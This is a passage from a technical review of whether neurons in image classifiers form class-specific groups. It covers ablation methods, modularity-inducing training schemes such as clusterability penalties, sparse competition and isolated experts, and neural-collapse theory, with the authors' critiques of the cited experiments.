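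The scores can also guide training. Hornischer and Leitgeb added a term to the loss that rewards the network when each output neuron is a strong reason for its own digit. Accuracy stayed above 99%, and the success rate on the harder test rose to between 60% and 80% for every digit. With a different term, which pushes each output neuron to be active only on its own digit, the success rate was well above 90% for all digits except 2. Training can evidently make a network easier to steer through groups of neurons, but these higher rates come from networks trained with the added terms, not from ordinary networks.

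### Redundancy

Removing a whole group solves part of the redundancy problem, because its members can no longer compensate for one another. Redundancy also explains why removing a random group often does so little damage. If 50 of 500 neurons support the digit 4, a random group of 50 contains only about five of them, and the network can usually still recognize the digit with the other 45.

Neurons outside the group can also substitute for those in it. Csordás and colleagues studied networks that added two separate pairs of numbers. They removed the weights identified as necessary for adding one pair from the hidden layers, but left the input and output layers complete. The network still added that pair correctly about 90% of the time. When they also reduced the input and output layers to the weights that the control mask had kept, a feedforward network's accuracy on the same pair fell to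 7%. They suggest that the full network contains several subnetworks, each able to do the task. A researcher who removed only one of them could therefore conclude that it does nothing.

The opposite experiment is to keep the group, switch off the rest of its layer, and measure how well the network can still tell 4s from other digits. If the network still does this well, the group can do the job without the rest of the layer, even if removing the group makes no difference because other neurons can replace it. If the network does badly, the group may still be essential in combination with others.

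Whether a test removes single neurons or groups matters especially with dropout, because dropout encourages redundancy. Zhou and colleagues found that removing any single neuron from a layer did much less damage to a class when that layer had dropout. Csordás and colleagues found that removing all the weights that only one class needed did more damage with dropout. The networks and data differed, but the findings are consistent if dropout spreads each class over more neurons while keeping the classes separate. Group tests could then detect specialisation that single-neuron tests would miss.

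### Replacing activity with zero or with the average

Switching off a neuron means replacing its activity with a chosen value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average over many images. In the last hidden layer, the difference between the two methods can be calculated exactly. Zero ablation removes a group's whole contribution to each logit, while mean ablation of a group $G$ lowers the logit for class $c$ by $\sum_{i \in G} (h_i - m_i) w_{ic}$, where $m_i$ is the average activation of neuron $i$. For each class, the resulting logits differ by the same amount on every image, which is equivalent to a change in the class's bias.

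This constant can make a group look like a specialist when it isn't one. Suppose a group adds 3 to the logit for 4 on every image and nothing to the other logits. The group doesn't help the network tell 4s from other digits. Yet zero ablation lowers the logit for 4 by 3, so the network misses many 4s and still recognises the other digits. Random groups are unlikely to have this effect, so the group could meet all three requirements. Mean ablation leaves every logit unchanged, which shows that a constant could replace the group.

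A true specialist group passes both tests. If a group adds 6 to the logit for 4 on images of 4s and nothing on other images, its average contribution is 0.6 when the ten digits are equally common. Mean ablation then lowers the logit for 4 by 5.4 on images of 4s and raises it by 0.6 on all others. As a result, the network misclassifies many 4s and may classify a few other digits as 4s.

In earlier layers, neither zero ablation nor mean ablation is always better. Morcos and colleagues compared them in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used zero ablation because mean ablation did significantly more damage. Hornischer and Leitgeb, drawing on work with language models, consider mean ablation better. Part of the disagreement may come from how often neurons fire. Suppose a neuron contributes 10 to a neuron above it on one image in five and nothing on the rest, and the upper neuron has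 a bias of −1 and no other input. Zero ablation silences the upper neuron on every image, which is correct for 80% of them. Mean ablation supplies a constant 2, so the upper neuron fires at 1 on every image, including the 80% on which it should be silent.

Another option is to replace the group's activity with its activity on a different, randomly chosen image. This keeps each neuron within its normal range and preserves how the group's neurons fire together. The replacement may still combine with the rest of the layer's activity in a way that did not occur in training, so repeating the test with many replacement images is more reliable than using one.

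## Evidence from networks trained or built to be modular

Some weights and neurons in ordinary networks matter mainly for one class, but they need not form groups that anyone could find and label. Researchers have therefore tried imposing groups, through an extra term in the training loss or through the network's wiring, and checking whether the groups specialise. Separating the groups is fairly easy. Filan and colleagues made dense networks more clusterable with a penalty and with clustered starting weights, and accuracy fell only a little. It is harder to show that a separated group also specialises in one class.

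### A penalty on connections between clusters

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, worked with small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with two dense hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained a network for one pass through the images and then used spectral clustering to divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into four matching clusters. For ten more passes, they added a term to the loss that favours weights inside clusters. A later version of the work, by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, bases this term on the following measure of clusterability:

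$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, I_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $I_{ij}$ is 1 if both belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much clusterability counts. (A second equation in the 2025 paper has a plus sign, which would reward connections between clusters, so the minus sign must be the intended one.)

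Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons D and E, with A and D in one cluster and B and E in the other. The weights inside the clusters are 2 and the weights between them are 1. The squared weights inside the clusters add up to 8 and those between them add up to 2, so $C$ is 8/10, or 0.8. Halving the weights between the clusters raises $C$ to 8/8.5, or 0.94. The 2024 formula used the weights themselves, so positive and negative weights could cancel. Squaring the weights prevents this, and it also means that one large weight between clusters lowers $C$ more than several small ones with the same total.

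Ordinary training left the clusters heavily connected. With two clusters, the best division of a CIFAR-10 network had a clusterability of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. With the extra term and four clusters, Golechha and colleagues reached a clusterability of 0.99 and reported that the network performed about as well as before.

The choice of clusters did not matter in the 2025 experiments. Spectral clustering gave a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappeared during training, so Golechha and colleagues divided the neurons into equal blocks in their existing order, usually from the first training step. This makes sense because the neurons of a dense layer are interchangeable before training. The loss also has no term for which neurons fire together or which class they support, so any specialisation must come from the classification task.

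### Switching clusters on and off

Golechha and colleagues tested specialisation in two ways. In the OFF test, they set one cluster's activations to zero and measured accuracy on each class, to see whether the class needs that cluster. In the ON test, they kept one cluster and set the other three to zero, to see whether that cluster is enough by itself.

Some clusters appeared to pass both tests. In one CIFAR-10 network, a single cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another could recognise ships on its own. The 2024 paper concluded that the penalty produces clusters that specialise in classes. The 2025 paper divided networks trained without the penalty into arbitrary blocks, applied the same tests, and found that these blocks specialised too. Golechha and colleagues now conclude that their clustered networks specialise no more than ordinary ones.

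Chance can easily produce blocks that look like specialists. Suppose recognising a truck depends mainly on three of the 64 neurons in a layer, and the layer is split into four blocks of 16 without regard to the neurons' roles. At least two of the three will fall into the same block about 61% of the time. With ten classes and four blocks, some block is then very likely to look important for some class.

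The ON test also has a weakness, because accuracy by class can't distinguish a perfect ship specialist from a network that answers "ship" to every image. Both have 100% accuracy on ships and 0% on everything else. Telling them apart requires counting how often the cluster's network calls other images ships.

The drop in accuracy is also uncertain. Golechha and colleagues report more than 95% accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class, but a network with a single convolutional layer normally does much worse on new images, so the figure is probably for training images. In a later test on other data, described below, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

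Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned three language models, GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, with the same penalty term. Two passes of fine-tuning raised the clusterability of four clusters in Pythia from 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance, to 0.97. The clusters in Gemma did not specialise in types of chemistry question, with or without the penalty, and the penalty made the model worse at answering them. In the modular GPT-2, no single cluster in the tested layer could give the right answer alone for 80% of the test items. A weight matrix can therefore be almost perfectly divided into clusters that still depend on one another through the rest of the network.

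### The size of the circuit behind each class

The second measure of interpretability, effective circuit size, gave a better result. A circuit here is what remains of a network after an automated procedure repeatedly removes connections that do not contribute to recognising a class. The effective circuit size is the circuit's share of the network's parameters. If 500 of 50,000 weights are enough to recognise a 4, the effective circuit size for that digit is 1%.

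On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits were larger than the clustered network's for every class, by 33% to 90% and by 61.25% on average. On MNIST, the ordinary network's circuits were 8% to 68% larger, with an average of 37.5%.

Golechha and colleagues argue that this reduction reflects a reorganisation of the network, not just the loss of weights between clusters. They count 1,024 such weights among the network's 271,424 parameters, or less than 0.4%. But the clustered layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and 1,024 of these are within clusters (four blocks of 16 × 16). The other 3,072, about 1.1% of the network, are between clusters.

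This undermines the argument because the circuits are so small. Even the largest CIFAR-10 circuit contains at most about 1% of the parameters, or some 2,700 weights, and the penalty drives more weights than that toward zero. If 750 of the 2,000 weights in an ordinary circuit run between the blocks, removing those alone would shrink the circuit to 1,250. A useful control would be to train another network with 3,072 randomly chosen weights removed from the same layer. If its circuits shrank as much, the gain would come from having fewer connections, whether or not they formed clusters.

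Golechha and colleagues also argue mathematically that clusters make a layer simpler. The number of nearly independent directions a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, and they estimate that dividing the layer into blocks of $n_1, \dots, n_k$ neurons reduces this number from about $e^{n_1 + \dots + n_k}$ to $e^{n_1} + \dots + e^{n_k}$. This estimate holds only if each feature stays within one block. A weight matrix made of separate blocks can still be invertible, and the layer can then reach every direction before the ReLU that it could reach without the blocks. The blocks restrict which inputs each neuron can use, but features can still spread over several blocks.

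### A penalty on long connections

In the method above, someone has to decide how many clusters there are. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, avoid this decision by giving every neuron a position in space and making long connections expensive. They call the method Brain-Inspired Modular Training, since brains also have reason to economise on wiring. The loss has the form

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

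where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$. This is an ℓ1 penalty whose strength depends on length. From time to time, the method also swaps the positions of two neurons in a layer if this shortens their connections. Each neuron keeps its weights when it moves, so the swap does not affect the network's answers. Searching for good swaps is expensive, which, as Golechha and colleagues point out, is why such methods do it only every so many steps.

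After training, neurons that work together tend to lie close together, and modules are often visible in a drawing of the network. Liu and colleagues report that these drawings show the parts of simple mathematical formulas, as well as interpretable features and decision boundaries in classification. For image classification, the reported benefit is mainly features that a person can interpret by eye. This is weaker evidence than an ablation that harms one class and spares the rest.

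The length penalty also gives little reason to expect one module per class. Suppose the outputs for 4 and 9 are one unit apart, and a neuron between them detects a vertical stroke and connects to each with a weight of 1. Its outgoing connections cover a total sideways distance of one unit, wherever it sits between the two outputs. Two detectors, each directly below its own output, would remove that distance but need a second set of connections from the pixels. If those connections add more to the penalty than removing the distance subtracts, sharing one detector gives a lower penalty. The length penalty may therefore favour a neuron that BEAN penalises for firing on images of both digits.

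### Modules that compete for images

Another approach restricts which neurons can be active instead of restricting the weights. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026), a hidden layer consists of several modules, and only one is active on each image. The network computes the strength of each module's response as $E_k(x) = \lVert h_k(x) \rVert$, where $h_k(x)$ is the vector of activations in module $k$. It keeps the module with the strongest response and sets the activations of the others to zero, so the classification loss updates only the selected module in that layer.

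To encourage clear choices without sending every image to one module, Rossigneux and Haroun convert the responses into probabilities and add a second loss:

$$q_k(x) = \frac{e^{E_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{E_j(x)/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{route}} = \overline{H(q(x))} - H(\bar q)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when all the probability lies on one module and largest when the modules are equally likely. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities differ. The first term is the average entropy over images, so lowering it concentrates each image's probability on fewer modules. The second term is the entropy of the average probabilities, so raising it spreads images over the modules.

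The loss is low only when the choice of module is confident for each image and varies across images. Suppose there are four modules and four images. If each image goes to a different module with certainty, the first term is 0 and the second is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the loss is −1.39. If all four images go to the same module with certainty, both terms are 0, and so is the loss. If each module has a 25% probability for every image, both terms are 1.39 and the loss is also 0.

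This loss doesn't use class labels, but images of related classes may still go to the same module because they produce similar responses in the layers below. Once a module receives many pictures of dogs, training improves it on dogs, which can make it respond to them more strongly.

Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network with three convolutional layers and three dense hidden layers of 512 neurons on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes from ImageNet. They divided the second dense layer into four modules and measured the mutual information between an image's class and its strongest module. With four modules this can be at most 1.39. In the ordinary network, they used arbitrary blocks for comparison. They also trained networks with the clusterability penalty of Golechha and colleagues:

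| Network | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Mutual information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 | 47.76% | 0.114 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.67% | 0.049 | 49.00% | 0.139 |
| Sparse competition | 57.84% | 0.649 | 48.94% | 0.493 |

On ImageNet-100, sparse competition lowered accuracy by about one point and raised the mutual information eighteenfold. The clusterability penalty lowered accuracy by about the same amount but barely changed the mutual information. On CIFAR-100, the differences in accuracy are smaller than the variation between training runs.

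Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. Rossigneux and Haroun used these categories only to evaluate the result. With four equally used modules, two unrelated classes would share a module about a quarter of the time, so two classes from the same category would share one about three quarters of the time.

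These modules specialise in categories rather than single classes, since each of the four is the main module for between 23 and 28 classes. Networks with more modules divided the classes more finely. When two classes shared a module in a network with four modules, they also shared one in a separately trained network with eight modules 28% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. If each module had split in half, the figure would be about 48%. The larger set of modules therefore partly refines the smaller one, but many related classes also end up in different modules.

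The largest tests of the method used stronger networks on the same 100 classes. A version of ResNet18 improved from 76.12% to 76.88% accuracy and had a mutual information of 1.07. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, lost 0.4 points of accuracy when the modules were in its second dense layer, while its mutual information rose from 0.07 to 1.12. The result therefore does not depend on the small network Rossigneux and Haroun used for most of their experiments.

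### Removing the competing modules

To test whether the network relies on these modules, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that its images activated most often, removed the modules one at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on a module's own classes with the loss on all others. The drops below are in percentage points, from one trained network per method:

| Network | Dense layer | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap |
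|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clusterability penalty | second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Sparse competition | second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability penalty | third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Sparse competition | third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, the gap for sparse competition is almost the same as for arbitrary blocks in an ordinary network. Removing a competing module did twice as much damage to its own classes as to others, a more favourable ratio than the one and a half times in the ordinary network. The third layer gives much clearer evidence, with a gap nearly three times as large as in the ordinary network and a ratio of about three to one.

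The clusterability penalty did better in this test than its low mutual information would suggest, with the largest gap of all in the second layer. This seems to conflict with the 2025 conclusion that clustered networks specialise no more than ordinary ones. But the clusters divided the classes very unevenly. In the third layer, one cluster owned 86 of the 100 and another owned two. A cluster that owns only two or three classes can have a large gap because those classes are unusual. One training run is also not enough to settle the matter.

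Even the competing modules are not independent specialists. Removing a module lowered accuracy on its own classes by only 22 to 27 points, from nearly 60%. The dense layers have no biases, so an image that lost its only active module and had no replacement would reach the output as all zeros, and all 100 classes would get the same score. Many images of these classes must therefore have used other modules, either before the removal or as replacements afterwards.

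Rossigneux and Haroun also tested whether training has to run one module at a time. In a control network, all modules stayed active during training and only the extra loss encouraged competition. Its strongest modules still carried a good deal of information about the class, but accuracy fell badly when only the strongest one was left on, so a module can be clearly associated with a class without being enough to identify it alone.

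Specialisation was stronger near the output. The mutual information was 0.41 when the first dense layer had modules, 0.50 for the second and 0.66 for the third. According to the results table, modules in the first layer lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while those in the third did not lower it. Each setting was trained only once. Ranadive and colleagues found the same dependence on depth when they removed selective neurons from ordinary networks.

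However, the modules are not necessarily assemblies. The network switches the neurons in a module on and off together, so they are active on the same images, but nothing encourages them to have similar outgoing weights. A module for dogs may contain some neurons that raise the score for poodles and others that lower it. Rossigneux and Haroun do not compare the weights within modules, so their results provide little evidence about weak parameter sharing.

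### One Hebbian assembly per digit

Competition between single neurons can also produce groups. Dabagia, Vempala and Papadimitriou (2022), in *Assemblies of neurons learn to classify well-separated distributions*, model an area of the brain in which neurons have random connections to the input and to one another. Their method has two simple rules:

- At each step, only the $k$ neurons that receive the most input fire.
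- If neuron $i$ fires and neuron $j$ fires at the next step, the weight from $i$ to $j$ grows by a factor of $1 + \beta$.

Suppose the model receives several 4s in a row. Some neurons get more input from the strokes of a 4 and fire first. The connections between them then strengthen, so they are more likely to fire again on the next 4. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a connection that takes part in ten such steps becomes about 2.6 times as strong. After a few examples, mostly the same group fires for new 4s. On MNIST, the method forms one such group, or assembly, per digit.

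Hebb's analogy fits this model much better than it fits BEAN, because the neurons are connected to one another and learn without an error signal. But the labels still have an effect, because the method presents the examples of one digit together. The evidence that groups specialize by class is that different 4s activate nearly the same group and other digits activate different ones. An active group alone is not evidence of this, because the limit on firing guarantees that every image, even a meaningless one, activates some group of $k$ neurons.

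The experiment therefore shows that similar inputs and competition are enough to form digit assemblies. It doesn't show that gradient descent forms them, because gradient descent doesn't limit the number of active neurons or strengthen connections whenever two neurons fire in succession.

### Ten isolated experts

*The Neural Division of Labor* (Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze, 2026) describes an MNIST network whose wiring assigns neurons to classes before training begins. The network starts with a small convolutional layer that all classes share. This layer feeds ten separate parts, called experts, one for each digit. Each expert has a layer of 64 neurons, a layer of 32 and a single output. No connections run between experts.

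The training loss compares the activity in the correct expert with the activity in all ten:

$$L = \sum_m \log \frac{\text{total activity on image } m}{\text{activity in the correct expert on image } m}$$

If the expert for 4 produces 9 of 10 units of activity on an image of a 4, the loss for that image is about 0.11. If it produces 5 of 10, the loss is 0.69. This form of the loss depends only on the correct expert's share of the activity, so doubling every activation leaves it unchanged. After training, Bazhenov and colleagues copied the weights into a spiking network, in which neurons communicate through brief pulses instead of continuous numbers.

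The experts reached 98.15% accuracy on MNIST. Bazhenov and colleagues give three slightly different figures for an ordinary network of the same width, between 98.18% and 98.55%, so isolation lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the experts reached 91.68% and the ordinary network 91.67%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 82.7% and 82.8%.

The isolated network has about 272,000 parameters, compared with 460,000 in the fully connected one. The difference comes from the second hidden layer onward. Fully connecting 640 neurons to 320 takes 204,800 weights, while ten separate blocks of 64 × 32 take 20,480. Most of the remaining weights connect the shared convolutional features to the first layer of the experts. Every expert receives every feature, so the experts for 4 and 9 can each learn their own detector for a vertical stroke.

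Bazhenov and colleagues also applied the new loss to a network that kept all its connections. It was equally accurate on MNIST, and most of its activity moved into the group assigned to the correct digit. It developed strong negative weights between groups, which suppressed the wrong ones. Isolated experts needed no such weights and used about 37,000 synaptic operations per image in these layers, compared with 492,000 for the connected version and 2.56 million for the ordinary network. Much of the functional specialisation can therefore come from the loss, while isolating the groups mainly removes the operations needed to suppress the wrong ones.

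They also plotted the weights of ordinary networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, saw no pattern by class and concluded that standard training doesn't produce modularity. Such a plot can't establish that, because the order of neurons in a dense layer is arbitrary and even perfect groups would look disordered until someone sorted the neurons. Clustering the weights and comparing the result with shuffled weights, as Filan and colleagues did, would be a suitable test.

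### Reading an expert and discovering one

In the isolated network, each neuron in the last hidden layer has exactly one outgoing weight, which leads to its own expert's output. The outgoing weights of all 32 neurons in the expert for the digit 4 lie on the same axis by construction, although their signs can differ. The designer assigned this group to the digit 4, so nobody has to infer its role from the weights.

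An ablation would also add little. Removing the expert for 4 leaves the other nine digits' scores unchanged and makes the score for 4 constant across images. The network can then no longer recognise 4s, and its accuracy on other digits falls only if that constant score exceeds the correct digit's score. The group would qualify as a specialist even if its neurons had learned something strange, such as recognising 4s by the thickness of the pen. The same result would be informative in an ordinary network, because a group chosen by its weights could have served several digits or none.

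Bazhenov and colleagues correctly emphasise that one can trace any decision to the expert that caused it, but the label of the winning output already identifies that expert. Explaining why the network classified a particular 9 as a 4 requires knowing which features raised the score for 4 and why the expert for 9 responded too weakly. The wiring narrows the search to two experts, and the remaining work is the same as in any other network with two hidden layers.

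Isolation is more clearly useful for changing a network. Bazhenov and colleagues trained networks on some of the digits and then on the rest, with only noisy average images of the first digits as reminders. Ordinary networks fell to between 20% and 30% accuracy on the first digits. When experts are isolated, it is clear which weights belong to the old ones, so one can freeze those weights while new experts learn. With freezing, accuracy on the first digits stayed between 80% and 90%. Isolation alone did not protect the first digits well enough. In one split of the digits, accuracy on them fell to about 40% when the old experts were free to change.

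### Separate parts that do not specialise

The main evidence against inferring function from structure comes from *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, *Nature Communications*, 2025). Béna and Goodman trained networks made of two recurrent modules, in which neurons pass activity back to one another over several time steps. Each module received its own MNIST digit, and a limited number of connections joined the two modules. The network had to report one of the digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were odd or even, so the modules had to exchange some information.

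Béna and Goodman found that keeping most connections inside modules was generally not enough to make each module specialise in its own digit, except at extreme levels of structural modularity. Several measures of specialisation gave qualitatively similar results, so the finding does not depend on a single definition.

The separation may have to be extreme. Two 100-neuron modules have 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Keeping only 1% of these still leaves 100, and identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits. Modules that look almost separate in a diagram can therefore still exchange all their information about the digits.

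Specialisation also required inputs with meaningfully separable features, and it was more likely when the network had few resources, such as neurons. The effect of limited resources makes sense, because a module with many spare neurons can easily represent the other module's digit as well as its own. Exactly how these conditions affected specialisation depended on the type of network. Specialisation also changed over time as information passed between the modules, so a module could begin by representing only its own digit and later represent both.

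In these experiments, a module specialises by handling either the first or the second input digit, whatever its value, rather than by recognising a particular class such as 4s. Specialisation should be easier with two separate inputs than with the single image an ordinary classifier receives. If structural modularity often fails to produce specialisation even with two inputs, structural modularity is weak evidence that a cluster in an ordinary classifier specialises in a class.

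The result also helps explain why the clusterability penalty and sparse competition behave differently. The penalty limits connections between clusters but allows all of them to work on every image. Sparse competition gives each image to one module per layer, which limits the neurons available and prevents the modules in that layer from sharing the work. Rossigneux and Haroun cite Béna and Goodman to support their choice to control how the network uses its modules instead of how it connects them.

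### Which designs make a network easier to read

Isolated experts are the best of these designs for finding the neurons that produce a digit's score. The MNIST expert for 4 has about 27,000 weights of its own, a tenth of the network, and the other nine experts cannot affect its score. This guarantees that the score comes from within that tenth, but a tenth is a loose upper bound on how much of the network is needed. In the much smaller networks of Golechha and colleagues, pruning left circuits of no more than about 3.5% of the weights for each digit, even without the clusterability penalty.

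Sparse competition in the last hidden layer has the strongest support as a way to learn something about how a network groups its classes, because the modules form without class labels and removing them does more damage to their own classes than to others. Its module labels are broad, though, so finding out how the network distinguishes two breeds of dog still requires studying the inside of a module.

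None of these designs has been shown to make a whole network readable. The clusterability penalty on CIFAR-10 applied to a layer with 1.5% of the network's parameters, while most of the rest were in the layer below. Sparse competition usually applied to one dense layer, and the isolated experts still share their first layer. The measures also don't test whether people understand the network. Circuit size is a count of weights, mutual information describes which module responds, and ablation shows what breaks when parts are removed. A more direct test would give people the groups and their labels, ask them to predict which images the network will misclassify, and compare their success with that of people given random groups.

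## What theory says about when neurons specialise by class

Networks designed to be modular show that class-specific groups are possible. Theory can help determine when ordinary training would produce such groups on its own. It can also provide a way to measure how much information is lost by treating a group as a unit.

### How well a group can stand for its members

In the last hidden layer, a group $G$ adds $\sum_{i \in G} h_i w_{ic}$ to the logit for class $c$. To summarise the group, one can replace each neuron's weight with the group's average weight $\bar w_c$, so that the contribution becomes $\bar w_c$ times the group's total activation. The exact contribution differs from this summary by

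$$E_c = \sum_{i \in G} h_i\,(w_{ic} - \bar w_c), \qquad |E_c| \le \sum_{i \in G} h_i\,|w_{ic} - \bar w_c|$$

The error is therefore at most the sum of each neuron's activation times the distance between its weight and the average weight. Suppose three neurons have weights of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 toward the digit 4 and fire at 1, 2 and 0. Their exact contribution is 1.9 + 4.0 + 0 = 5.9. The summary gives 2.0 × 3 = 6.0. The bound is 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.1, which equals the actual error here.

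Similar firing also reduces the error. The distances $w_{ic} - \bar w_c$ add up to zero, so subtracting the group's average activation $\bar h$ from every $h_i$ changes nothing:

$$E_c = \sum_{i \in G} (h_i - \bar h)(w_{ic} - \bar w_c)$$

If the three neurons all fire at 1, the summary is exact even though their weights differ. In an assembly, where both the weights and the activations are similar, the error is a sum of products of two small numbers. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every logit, the summary can't change the predicted class on any image where the top logit leads by more than $2\varepsilon$.

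In the networks that Gao and colleagues trained with BEAN, neurons in the same group differed by roughly 14% of a typical weight, so each was about 10% from the centre of its group. The summary's error would then be at most about a tenth of what the group adds to its own digit's logit. The scale of a ReLU neuron's weights is partly arbitrary, so this bound is useful only after rescaling the neurons to give their outgoing weight vectors the same length.

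For a layer of 500 neurons in ten groups, the summary replaces 500 activations per image with ten totals, and 5,000 outgoing weights with 100 averages. But it doesn't explain why a group fired, because the totals still depend on all 392,000 weights from the pixels, and neurons with equal outgoing weights may detect different strokes. A single neuron can replace a group only if the incoming weights of the group's neurons also point in the same direction.

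### Orthogonal activity means separate neurons

The main argument for specialisation begins with the average activity of the layer on each class. For the digit 4 this is a list of numbers $\mu_4$, one per neuron, and for the digit 9 it is another list, $\mu_9$. The two lists are orthogonal if

$$\sum_i \mu_{4,i}\,\mu_{9,i} = 0$$

ReLU activations are never negative, so no term in this sum can be negative, and the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Each neuron must therefore average zero on 4s, on 9s or on both. A neuron that averages zero on a digit never fires for it, because no negative activations can cancel positive ones. If the averages for all ten digits are orthogonal to one another, every neuron that fires at all fires for exactly one digit, and its class selectivity index is 1.

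Both conditions are necessary. If activations could be negative, two neurons could average (1, 1) on 4s and (1, −1) on 9s. These averages are orthogonal, but both neurons respond to both digits. If the averages are only nearly orthogonal, a neuron can still respond to both digits. For example, averages of (3, 0.3) on 4s and (0.3, 3) on 9s have a cosine of about 0.2, and each neuron responds strongly to one digit and weakly to the other.

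### Neural collapse

Research on neural collapse gives a reason to expect orthogonality. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported in 2020 that, late in training, all training images of a class produce nearly the same activity in the last hidden layer of many classifiers. The class averages also spread as far apart as possible, and the outgoing weights for each class line up with that class's average.

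In the original description of neural collapse, researchers first subtract the overall average activity. The ten class averages then have equal lengths and equal angles between them, with a cosine of −1/9 for every pair. Ten orthogonal averages would produce this pattern after centring, but so would the same averages with a constant added to every neuron, which would make every neuron fire for every digit. A report of neural collapse is therefore evidence of class specialists only if the averages were also orthogonal before centring.

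Theories that include the ReLU predict this stronger condition. Two vectors without negative entries can't be more than 90 degrees apart, so orthogonality is the greatest separation that class averages can reach. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, showed that a ReLU leaves the orthogonal arrangement of the best solution intact. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, proved a similar result for cross-entropy. They minimised

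$$\text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } H \ge 0$$

where $W$ contains the outgoing weights, $H$ contains the activations on all training images, and the constants $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ set the strength of the two penalties. The model treats the activations as free variables, on the assumption that the layers below can produce whatever activity is best.

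Provided the penalties are not so strong that the best solution is all zeros, every image of a class produces the same activity at the minimum, and the class averages are orthogonal and equally long. The outgoing weights of a neuron that fires at level $h_i$ for the digit 4 are proportional to

$$h_i \times (0.9 \text{ toward } 4,\; -0.1 \text{ toward each of the other nine digits})$$

These weights are already centred. All neurons for the digit 4 have the same pattern of outgoing weights and fire on the same images, so they form an assembly. Weak sharing therefore follows from the ordinary loss with two standard penalties, without a term like BEAN's that compares neurons.

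The theorem doesn't determine how many neurons each digit gets. One neuron firing at 3 and nine neurons each firing at 1 both give an average of length 3. A network could therefore reach the minimum with very unequal groups, such as those Meyes and colleagues found for trousers and pullovers.

The result assumes equally common classes, penalties on both weights and activity, and training that reaches the best possible solution. The assumption of equally common classes matters little for specialisation. According to *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024), when some classes are more common than others, the class averages remain orthogonal and differ only in length.

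The layer must also have at least as many neurons as classes. A layer of 500 neurons easily meets this condition for ten digits, but ResNet18 has only 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, so it can't have a separate neuron for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Whether the layers below can produce such activity

Treating activations as free variables ignores the images. Hong and Ling therefore also studied networks with one hidden layer, where each neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels followed by a ReLU. For exact collapse, there must be a set of incoming weights $\beta$ for each digit such that

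$$\beta \cdot x = 1 \text{ for every image } x \text{ of that digit}, \qquad \beta \cdot x \le 0 \text{ for every other image}$$

Hong and Ling proved that no such weights exist if the classes are not linearly separable, however wide the layer is. Collapse is also impossible if there are fewer input values than images per class, unless the images happen to satisfy the equations exactly. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit but only 784 pixels per image, so each $\beta$ would have to satisfy about 6,000 equations with 784 adjustable numbers. Exact collapse is therefore practically impossible for an MNIST network with one hidden layer.

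Specialists are still possible, since they need only the second condition and some positive response to their own digit. A neuron could fire at 0.5 on some 4s, at 3 on others, and never on any other digit. But different neurons that specialise in 4s may then fire on different 4s, so the group might be an assembly only in the looser sense that its neurons share a class.

A second hidden layer makes collapse much easier. Hong and Ling proved that collapse is possible even when the first layer's weights are random, provided its width grows somewhat faster than the number of training images. When they widened the random first layer in tests on 5,000 Fashion-MNIST images, the class averages and outgoing weights came closer to the predicted pattern. With 20,000 neurons, the relative error was still around one part in a thousand, which they attribute to slow training.

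A network trained on very few images can collapse without learning to recognise new ones. If the training images are linearly independent, which requires at least as many pixels as images, weights that produce collapse exist for any labels, even random ones. Gao and colleagues interpreted their groups for 4 and for 9 and 7 in a network trained on only 100 images. Even a network with one hidden layer could have a group that fires identically on all ten training 4s and on no other training image, without having learned to recognise new 4s. Hong and Ling show that a collapsed two-class network can perform close to chance on new data when the noise is large. Evidence that a group specialises in a digit should therefore come from images outside the training set.

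### How training could create the groups

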